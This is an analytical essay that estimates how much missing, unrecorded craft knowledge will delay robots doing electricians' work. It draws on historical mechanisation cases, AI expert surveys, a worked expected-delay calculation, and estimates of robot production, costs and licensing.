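In 2015 the American company Construction Robotics introduced SAM, a robot arm that spreads mortar on bricks and places them. According to press reports, it laid 3,000 bricks a day, compared with about 500 for a bricklayer. But people loaded the bricks and mortar, smoothed the joints and built the corners, so the robot's figure was partly the crew's work. The Australian company FBR said in the same year that its truck-mounted machine would lay 1,000 bricks an hour. In 2018 the machine built the walls of a three-bedroom house in under three days, a much lower average speed. Monumental, a Dutch company, has since used small mobile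 robots to lay brick walls on paid jobs, but people still lay the great majority of bricks.

Brian Potter, who writes about the economics of construction, suggests in *Where Are the Robotic Bricklayers?* (2021) that mortar is one reason bricklaying has been hard to mechanise. Its stiffness changes as it moves, so applying it takes many small adjustments that bricklayers probably find hard to explain. On this view, Gilbreth recorded the bricklayers' movements but missed the tacit knowledge that mattered most for building a machine.

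FBR's experience suggests that mortar is only part of the explanation. Its machine glues large blocks together, so it doesn't need a bricklayer's feel for mortar, yet it hasn't taken over the trade either. A long boom on a truck needs space, suitable blocks and enough work to pay for it, while a bricklayer with a trowel can build around a window or repair a garden wall. Builders can also use concrete panels or timber frames instead of bricks, which makes automating bricklaying less worthwhile. Cost and varied surroundings therefore seem more likely than missing knowledge to be the main obstacle, though mortar probably delayed the earlier machines.

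### What technical books did for Japan

In *Codification, Technology Absorption, and the Globalization of the Industrial Revolution*, Juhász, Sakabe and Weinstein (2025) measure how much difference writing knowledge down makes to whole industries, which none of these cases does. They searched library catalogues in 33 languages and found that 84% of the technical books available in 1870 were in English, French, German or Italian, while 71 books were in Arabic.

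Japanese had few technical books in 1870, but by 1890 it had more than any other language except English and French. Translators struggled at first because Japanese lacked words for the new machines. The government paid for technical dictionaries and then for translations, and it employed 74% of the translators.

Between 1883 and 1896 the share of manufactured goods in Japan's exports tripled. To test whether the books had helped, Juhász and colleagues worked out which industries had the most to gain from them. They compared the words in each industry's English technical manuals with the words in British patents from 1780 to 1852, using a measure called cosine similarity. If word *i* has weight *aᵢ* in the manuals and *bᵢ* in the patents, the similarity is

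Σ*aᵢbᵢ* / (√Σ*aᵢ*² × √Σ*bᵢ*²)

Suppose only two words counted, with weights of 3 and 4 in a spinning manual and 4 and 3 in the patents. The similarity would be 24/(5 × 5), or 0.96. A manual that shared no words with the patents would score zero. Textiles scored high and charcoal low, as one would expect from the inventions of the period.

Japanese industries with higher scores grew faster. A score one standard deviation higher, a typical difference between industries, was associated with exports growing 12 percentage points a year faster and productivity growing 1.2 points a year faster. Over thirty years, the extra productivity growth would make an industry about 40% more productive than it would otherwise have been. The extra export growth would multiply its exports roughly thirtyfold, which is believable only because many industries had exported almost nothing.

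The timing supports the idea that the books were a cause. Before 1890 Japan's high-scoring industries had no such advantage, although the country had opened to trade and reformed its government decades earlier. Regions that used one of the four main technical languages showed a similar but smaller effect, while other regions on average did not. But something else, such as foreign engineers or students returning from abroad, could have helped the same industries at the same time. Juhász and colleagues describe access to technical knowledge as possibly necessary but not sufficient.

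The study is good evidence that codifying knowledge can matter a great deal to people who otherwise have no access to it. It is weaker evidence about the trades today, because AI models have already been trained on the electrical code and the manuals. Japan's translators also supplied instructions for choosing and running machines. Readers could then practise on those machines, so the books did not have to convey tacit knowledge.

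### The cases side by side

| Case | What the craftsman knew | Did the makers obtain it? | Route | Years from first working version to general use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taylor's slide rule | Cutting speeds and feeds, from experience | Mostly no, but they found better ones | Experiment | Unclear; about 20 years of work came first |
| Record-playback | How to move the tool | Yes | Recording | Never, for machine tools |
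| Numerical control | How to plan and make the cuts | Partly | Programming, often with machinists' help | More than 30 |
| Owens bottle machine | How to gather and blow glass | Yes, but hardly used it | A different process | About 15 |
| Home bread machine | How to knead and judge dough | Partly | An engineer's apprenticeship | A few, in homes only |
| Campbell and GE expert systems | How to find faults | Partly | Interviews | Never |
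| Bricklaying machines | How to handle bricks and mortar | The movements, but perhaps not the feel | Motion study, then robots and adhesive | Over 100 so far |

Only the bottle machine and numerical control came to do most of the work they were built for across a whole trade, and both relied mainly on something other than copying the craftsman's movements. That fits Binder's expectation, but two cases are weak evidence. If copying the skill and avoiding it were equally likely to succeed, two successes would use the same approach half the time. An average of the periods is no more reliable, because they range from a few years to over a century and some have not ended.

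The choice of cases also makes missing knowledge look less important than it may have been. People remember these cases because somebody built a machine. An engineer who spent a year with a craftsman in 1920, failed to understand the skill and gave up would have left no machine for a historian to write about. Most of the successes also come from factories, where manufacturers could choose the materials and repeat the same job. GE's locomotive program dealt with repairs, but a mechanic still had to do them.

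Sewing clothes has been only partly mechanised. Elias Howe patented a sewing machine in 1846, and within a few decades machines were doing most stitching. But people still pick up the cloth, line up the edges and guide them under the needle. Japan's government funded a large research programme on automatic sewing in the 1980s, and in the 2010s the inventor Jonathan Zornow got a robot to sew a T-shirt by stiffening the fabric with a plastic that washes out. Neither project has replaced sewing machine operators.

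Knowledge of how to sew garments can hardly be scarce, since millions of people have it and many work in factories where an employer could film them. But some of it is tacit, such as how hard to pull a stretchy fabric, which film doesn't record. Limp cloth is also hard for robots to see and handle, and because garment workers earn low wages, employers would gain little by replacing them. The historical record doesn't show which of these obstacles would prevent automation without the others.

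## How much delay to put in a forecast

Historical lags in mechanisation vary too much to average, so a forecaster has to estimate the delay caused by missing craft knowledge in some other way. Published forecasts help only a little, because they predict different events and the main ones give no separate figure for the effect of missing knowledge.

### What AI researchers expected in 2023

The best-known forecast of automating an electrician's work is already dated. It comes from *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024), which surveyed 2,778 researchers in the autumn of 2023 and got about 250 answers on each of 39 tasks. One task was for a machine to "physically install the electrical wiring in a new home". The machine would receive "a one-sentence description of the task" and whatever facts about the house a human electrician would need, then work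 "without more input from humans". The combined answers gave an even chance that this would be feasible within 17 years, or by about 2040.

"Feasible" meant that one of the best-resourced laboratories could do it in less than a year if it chose to. The date is therefore for a possible demonstration, and builders might wait much longer for a robot they could hire. The laboratory would also have up to a year to prepare, long enough to record a great deal of wiring. Researchers who took the wording literally would have counted missing recordings as a delay only if collecting them took more than a year.

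Small changes in the questions moved the answers by decades. Half of the researchers estimated the year by which an event would reach a given probability, and the rest estimated its probability by a given year. For machines outperforming people at every task, the first group's even-odds date was 17 years away and the second group's was 34. The combined date for that event was 2047, but for the automation of every *occupation*, which sounds like much the same thing, it was 2116. Nobody asked these researchers when the occupation of electrician would be automatable, and they might have given a much later date than 2040.

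The researchers expected house wiring to be automated in 17 years and a long-standing mathematical problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, to be solved in 27. Robots still cannot wire a house, but on 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, the most famous of those problems. He had found the proof with the company's AI model Claude. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, reports that the proof is 17 million lines of computer code and that independent mathematicians verified it the next day with several checking programs.

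The survey's wording ruled out human help, and Alpöge guided the search, according to MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026). A strict judge might therefore say the mathematical milestone has not been met. But AI has come far closer to it than to wiring a house, and did so more than twenty years before the researchers expected.

The reversal doesn't prove that missing craft knowledge holds robots back, because limited hardware or the difficulty of scoring a robot's attempts would have led to the same result. Mathematicians publish their work, so AI models could learn from an enormous written record, whereas electricians' work is mostly unrecorded. But mathematics also requires no physical work, and a computer can check each step of a proof, so a model can practise safely for as long as its owner will pay for the computing.

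The reversal shows that AI researchers could not reliably put these tasks in order. Its implication for the date of house wiring is less clear. If the researchers underestimated AI in general, 2040 is too late. But progress may instead have gone to subjects with good records and automatic checking, and then success in mathematics is weak evidence about wiring. In the survey's 2025 journal version, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues note that 15 of the 18 task forecasts first collected in 2016 had since moved later, so experts have erred in both directions.

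### Forecasts made since then

*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes a panel of 339 experts who make forecasts every month. In 2025 the median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve, or help to solve, a Millennium Prize problem by 2040. The panel answered a set of questions about robotics in 2026, but its best-known date is for office work. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026) reports that the median expert expects artificial general intelligence by 2050, if it comes this century. The institute's definition covers only occupations that are primarily non-physical, so a machine could meet it without being able to do manual work.

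The AI Futures Project expects AI to take over office work much sooner. Its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) gives a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028. This forecast, too, leaves out physical work, so anyone who uses it to estimate when electricians' work will be automated has to add the time needed to build and teach robots. Cotra's and Lee's dates, which are about forty years apart, do cover physical work, but they are for a milestone far beyond wiring houses.

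Metaculus' *Construction Workers* also collects forecasts, but of jobs: how construction employment in 2027, 2030 and 2035 will compare with its 2025 level. Nathan Metzger, one of the site's professional forecasters, expects an AI boom to require more building, but also sees a good chance that robots will be able to do all of these jobs by 2035. Another thinks chatbots will help some householders manage without an electrician or plumber, though only at the margin. Employment could therefore rise for years while robots learn the work, and a forecaster who watched only the number of jobs would miss the robots' progress.

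Nordqvist (2026), in *Why hands-on jobs remain less exposed to AI*, reports that the US Bureau of Labor Statistics now expects 9% more electricians in 2035 than in 2025, an increase of 75,900, and 7% more plumbers, compared with 3.5% growth for all jobs. Part of the demand for electricians comes from AI, because data centres and the power grid need wiring. In August 2026 the bureau also began sorting occupations into four categories of exposure to AI. The underlying measures mostly concern language models, so a low rating means that chatbots do little of the work, but gives almost no information about robots. The bureau warns that the categories are not forecasts of job losses. It adds that the measures treat tasks as independent, which is close to Piore's complaint about judging a job by its list of tasks.

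None of these forecasts models craft knowledge explicitly. The researchers surveyed in 2023 and the forecasters on Metaculus may have considered it, so their figures may include an allowance of unknown size. The exposure categories leave it out. Stanford University's *The Stanford Emerging Technology Review 2026* (2026) comes closest, stating that the speed of progress in robotics depends partly on high-quality training data, but it does not estimate the effect in years.

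Adding the three-year delay to the survey's 2040 date would probably count missing knowledge twice, since the survey question covered the whole task. It would be legitimate to add the delay to a date calculated from robot prices and production, which don't reflect missing knowledge.

### Calculating the delay

Let *K* be the number of years until robots have the necessary craft knowledge, and *O* the number of years until the last of the other requirements is met. If people work on everything at once, automation arrives at whichever is later. The expected delay from missing knowledge is then

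delay = E[max(*K*, *O*)] − E[*O*]

where E means the average over all the possibilities, weighted by their probability.

Suppose knowledge takes 3, 8 or 15 years and everything else takes 5, 10 or 20. The three values in each set are equally likely, and the two times are independent. The table gives the date of automation for each of the nine combinations, with the years added by knowledge in brackets.

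| | Everything else: 5 years | 10 years | 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge: 3 years | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| Knowledge: 8 years | 8 (+3) | 10 | 20 |
| Knowledge: 15 years | 15 (+10) | 15 (+5) | 20 |

The nine dates average 13.7 years. Without the knowledge requirement, the average would be 11.7. Missing knowledge takes 8.7 years on average to supply, but it adds 2.0 years to the average date because it determines the date in only three of the nine cases.

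A forecaster who compares the averages will see that 8.7 is less than 11.7 and wrongly conclude that knowledge causes no delay. One who adds the averages will put automation 20.3 years away, more than six years too late.

Adding is correct, however, if the work has to happen in sequence. Suppose the 5, 10 or 20 years are the time needed to develop better hands and touch sensors, and nobody can make useful recordings until they exist. Collecting the knowledge then starts when the hands are ready and adds the full 8.7 years. Whether recording can start now therefore matters more in this example than how long it takes. If it can start now, even doubling all three knowledge times, to 6, 16 and 30 years, would raise the delay only to 8.1 years.

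The two times may also be related. If they are always long together, so that knowledge takes 15 years only when everything else takes 20, knowledge never comes last and the delay is zero. If knowledge always takes longest when everything else is fastest, the delay is 3.3 years. Some connection seems likely, since better AI would help engineers design robot hands and help robots learn from fewer recordings.

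Rapid progress in AI could nonetheless make missing knowledge matter more. Suppose AI engineers halve the time for everything else, to 2.5, 5 or 10 years, but recording tradespeople takes as long as before because people still have to do the work in front of a camera. Automation then arrives after 9.9 years on average instead of 13.7, but the delay due to missing knowledge roughly doubles, from 2.0 years to 4.1. Anyone who believes the AI Futures Project's dates should therefore expect the trades to be automated sooner, but allow more delay for missing recordings.

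The method doesn't divide the wait into shares that add up to the total. In the original example, removing all the other requirements would save only 5.0 years, because the knowledge would still take 8.7 years to arrive. Removing the knowledge requirement alone would save 2.0 years. Those savings add up to 7.0 years of the 13.7-year wait, and the remaining 6.7 years would disappear only if both obstacles were removed.

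### Hands and reliability

Holson estimates that home robots will take at least six years to have good enough hands, and Brooks estimates that profitable humanoids will take more than ten. Robots already plug flexible cables into battery packs at a factory, which suggests that the simpler parts of wiring may take less time.

A robot also has to be reliable, and we can roughly estimate how reliable. Suppose that a new house has 500 electrical connections, and that one bad connection in a hundred eventually starts a fire that does $300,000 of damage. Each bad connection then costs $3,000 on average. A robot that gets one connection in 1,000 wrong will leave an average of half a bad connection per house, at an expected cost of $1,500. If an electrician would take 150 hours to wire the house at $50 an hour, the expected damage equals a fifth of the $7,500 labour bill. With one error in 10,000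 connections, it falls to $150, which an insurer could easily cover. The robot could also catch many of its own mistakes by measuring each joint's resistance and recording how tightly it turned each screw.

It is hard to tell how much of today's unreliability comes from robots' hands. Nordqvist points out that Stanford's success rate of about 12% for household tasks came from a contest in simulated homes. The best software failed at most of the long tasks there, even without physical problems such as worn motors or grippers too wide for a sleeve. This supports Hausman and Springenberg's view that robots mainly lack intelligence, although a simulated robot can also have clumsy hands.

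### Robot production

In *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?*, Denain and Rivière (2026) of Epoch AI estimate that manufacturers built about 16,000 humanoid robots in 2025 and had been doubling output every six months. They don't trust the trend, because most buyers wanted the robots for research or publicity. Instead they ask what would happen if robots suddenly became useful for most manual work at the end of 2027.

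New factories would take six to nine months to build in China and usually two years or more in the West. The scarcest parts would be precision reducers, the gears that let a small fast motor move a heavy limb. A humanoid needs 20 to 40 of them, and current world output would be enough for about 500,000 humanoids a year. Denain and Rivière conclude that manufacturers could clearly be making 1.5 to 3 million humanoids a year by the end of 2030, and plausibly 5 to 10 million. Highly dexterous hands, which matter more for electrical work than for moving boxes, could triple the number of reducers per robot.

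Banks have published forecasts that don't assume such a leap in ability. Fortune (2026) reports that Bank of America expects shipments to grow from 90,000 humanoids in 2026 to 1.2 million in 2030. Dumitrescu (2026) reports in *Producția de roboți umanoizi în SUA ar putea ajunge la 400.000* that J.P. Morgan thinks American output alone could reach 400,000 by then. These forecasts can change quickly. In September, Goldman Sachs tripled its forecast for 2030, according to Darth Sahara (2026) in *Goldman Sachs утроил прогноз по выпуску гуманоидных роботов к 2030 году*.

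Production seems unlikely to delay the first robot electricians for long. The official projection implies that the United States has about 840,000 electricians, so doing a tenth of their work would take 84,000 robots if each did as much as one person. That is 7% of the output Bank of America expects in 2030. Electrical contractors would have to compete for robots with warehouses and factories, but they could afford to bid high because they would be replacing well-paid workers. Replacing most of the world's tradespeople, however, could take many years of production.

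### Cost against wages

Fortune puts the cost of building a humanoid robot at $90,000 to $100,000 for Western companies still at the pilot stage. The parts for a Chinese one cost $35,000 in 2025, and Bank of America expects that to fall below $17,000 by 2030. If a contractor pays $100,000 for a robot that lasts for 6,000 hours of work, the robot costs about $17 an hour. On a site with new houses, one electrician who costs $50 an hour might oversee five robots, which adds $10 an hour to the cost of each. At $27 an hour, the robot does the same work for less than an electrician if it works at just over half the electrician's speed.

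Robots are much harder to use profitably for repairs. If somebody has to drive the robot to an old house, carry it past the furniture and stay until it finishes, that person's time costs $50 an hour on top of the robot's $17. The robot would have to work a third faster than an electrician to break even. Even a $30,000 robot would have to be 10% faster, because most of the expense is the companion's time. So repair robots need either to travel and work alone or to have a companion who earns much less than an electrician. In the second case, the contractor might do better without the robot, by having the companion do the repair with guidance through an earpiece.

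### Licensing and liability

Licensing will probably delay automation less on building sites than in people's homes. In much of the United States, apprentices may wire a new house under a licensed electrician who is responsible for their work, and an inspector checks the wiring before the builders close the walls. A contractor could try to use robots under the same arrangement. The inspector would check the robots' wiring, and the electrician could show an insurer the robot's record of every joint.

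A robot that repairs an old house alone doesn't fit this arrangement, since no licensed person is there and an inspector may never see the work. Lawmakers would probably have to write new rules. The National Electrical Code, the model for most American states, comes out in a new edition every three years, and states then take time to adopt it, so one round could easily take four years. Liability is also harder to assign in an old house, because a fire that breaks out a month after the robot's visit may have started at the new joint or at a seventy-year-old one behind the next wall.

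### Wiring new houses and repairing old ones

The two jobs need different estimates. Here, automation means that robots do a tenth of the hours of work in the job in the United States, including work in houses where an electrician oversees several robots. The inputs are all rough judgements, and the three values in each list are equally likely.

| Years from the end of 2026 | Wiring new houses | Repairing old houses |
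|---|---|---|
| Craft knowledge | 2, 5 or 10 | 5, 12 or 25 |
| Hands and reliability | 4, 8 or 15 | 6, 12 or 20 |
| Production, cost and licensing, once the hands are ready | 2 more | 4 more |

New houses have drawings, open walls and no occupants, and the same few operations recur hundreds of times. Stanford University says that, in general, robots do best in predictable conditions and people do best in unpredictable ones. If robot models need only a few hours of new recordings for each operation, two years should be enough to supply the knowledge. Ten years allows for several rounds of recording, failure and correction. Plug-in wiring could make some of the recordings unnecessary.

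For old houses, the delay could be five years if an AI system can work out most faults from general knowledge and a meter, as a good electrician does on a first visit. It could be twenty-five if robots need many examples of faults that each electrician sees once a year or less, and recordings of those faults accumulate slowly. The manual skills also take longer to automate, because the robot has to work in lofts and crawl spaces.

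If all the recording can start now, unrecorded knowledge delays robots by 0.4 years in new houses and 3.0 years in old ones. The table also shows the delay if some of the recording has to wait for better hands and sensors. In the middle row, companies can record half of the knowledge now and start on the rest once they have both finished the first half and acquired the better hands.

| Recording that must wait for better hands | Delay for new houses | Delay for old houses |
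|---|---|---|
| None | 0.4 years | 3.0 years |
| Half | 1.3 years | 4.3 years |
| All | 3.7 years | 10.0 years |

Even in the bottom row, unrecorded knowledge adds less to the forecast than its own average delay of 5.7 years for new houses and 14 years for old ones, because companies can keep recording it while factories expand and lawmakers debate.

The bottom row is probably too pessimistic. HUMXN has already announced that it will record electricians on real jobs, and an electrician's screwdriver can carry a force sensor long before a robot has good fingers. But some of the knowledge may have to wait for the robot's hand, because a robot has to practise with a new kind of hand and cannot learn exactly how hard to grip from recordings of a human palm. A delay between the top two rows seems reasonable, about one year for new houses and three or four for old ones.

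With no allowance for unrecorded knowledge, these inputs give an average of 11 years before robots work in new houses and almost 17 before they work in old ones. A delay of one year is too small to matter in a forecast that could be wrong by a decade. A delay of three or four years for old houses is worth including, though hardware and reliability still account for more of the uncertainty.

The figure for old houses depends heavily on the 25-year case, which accounts for more than nine-tenths of the delay when all the recording can start now. If the slowest plausible time were 15 years instead of 25, the delay would fall from 3.0 years to 0.8. People who disagree about whether craft knowledge matters could therefore save time by focusing on this number. They would have to decide whether robots need recordings of rare faults or can work out the causes as they go.

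### What should change the estimate

Some observations would change the estimated delay from missing knowledge, and others would change the estimates for other factors. Good news about hardware should move the forecast date earlier, but it also makes any missing knowledge more likely to be the binding constraint.

- **Electricians succeed by remote control where the same robot fails alone.** This would point to missing knowledge, so the delay should go up. If the electricians fail too, the hardware estimate should go up instead.
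- **A robot wires panels it has never seen after a few hours of recordings.** The knowledge estimate for new houses should fall towards two years. Success on the same model of panel as in the recordings would mean little.
- **Adding touch data makes a large difference to how well robots find loose joints.** More of the recording may then have to wait for sensors, which moves the estimate down the table above.
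- **Companies sell large collections of trade recordings that include forces and failed attempts.** The knowledge estimate should fall, especially if the recordings come from repairs in old houses. If prices rise sharply because tradespeople refuse to take part, it should go up.
- **An insurer covers wiring by robots at an ordinary price.** Insurers lose money if they are wrong about reliability, so this would be better evidence than a company's demonstration video.
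- **A state lets a robot do electrical repairs with no electrician present.** This would shorten the last stage for old houses and leave less time to finish recording.
- **Cheap robots that learn from video go on sale.** On Metaculus' *Before 2030, will a commercially available, general-purpose robot capable of learning*, 112 forecasters put the chance of one priced under $20,000 before 2030 at 74%. Since a robot could meet that description by learning to fold towels, its arrival should move the cost estimate more than the knowledge estimate.

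The most informative test for old houses may be one in which an AI system guides untrained people, with no robot involved. Researchers would send them with cameras and earpieces to old houses with real faults, and the system would help them find the cause. The chance that this works in at least half of the cases by the end of 2028 might be 40% if acquiring the craft knowledge will take 5 years, 15% if it will take 12, and 5% if it will take 25.

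The three cases start out equally likely, so after a success their probabilities would be proportional to those figures, at 67%, 25% and 8%. The delay for old houses, if recording can start now, would fall from 3.0 years to 0.9. A failure would raise it only to 3.5, because failure by 2028 is likely in all three cases. The trial would test knowledge of where to look and what to measure, and a robot would still have to learn the movements of the repair. But the trial would cost little, and it bears directly on the 25-year case, which contributes most of the delay.
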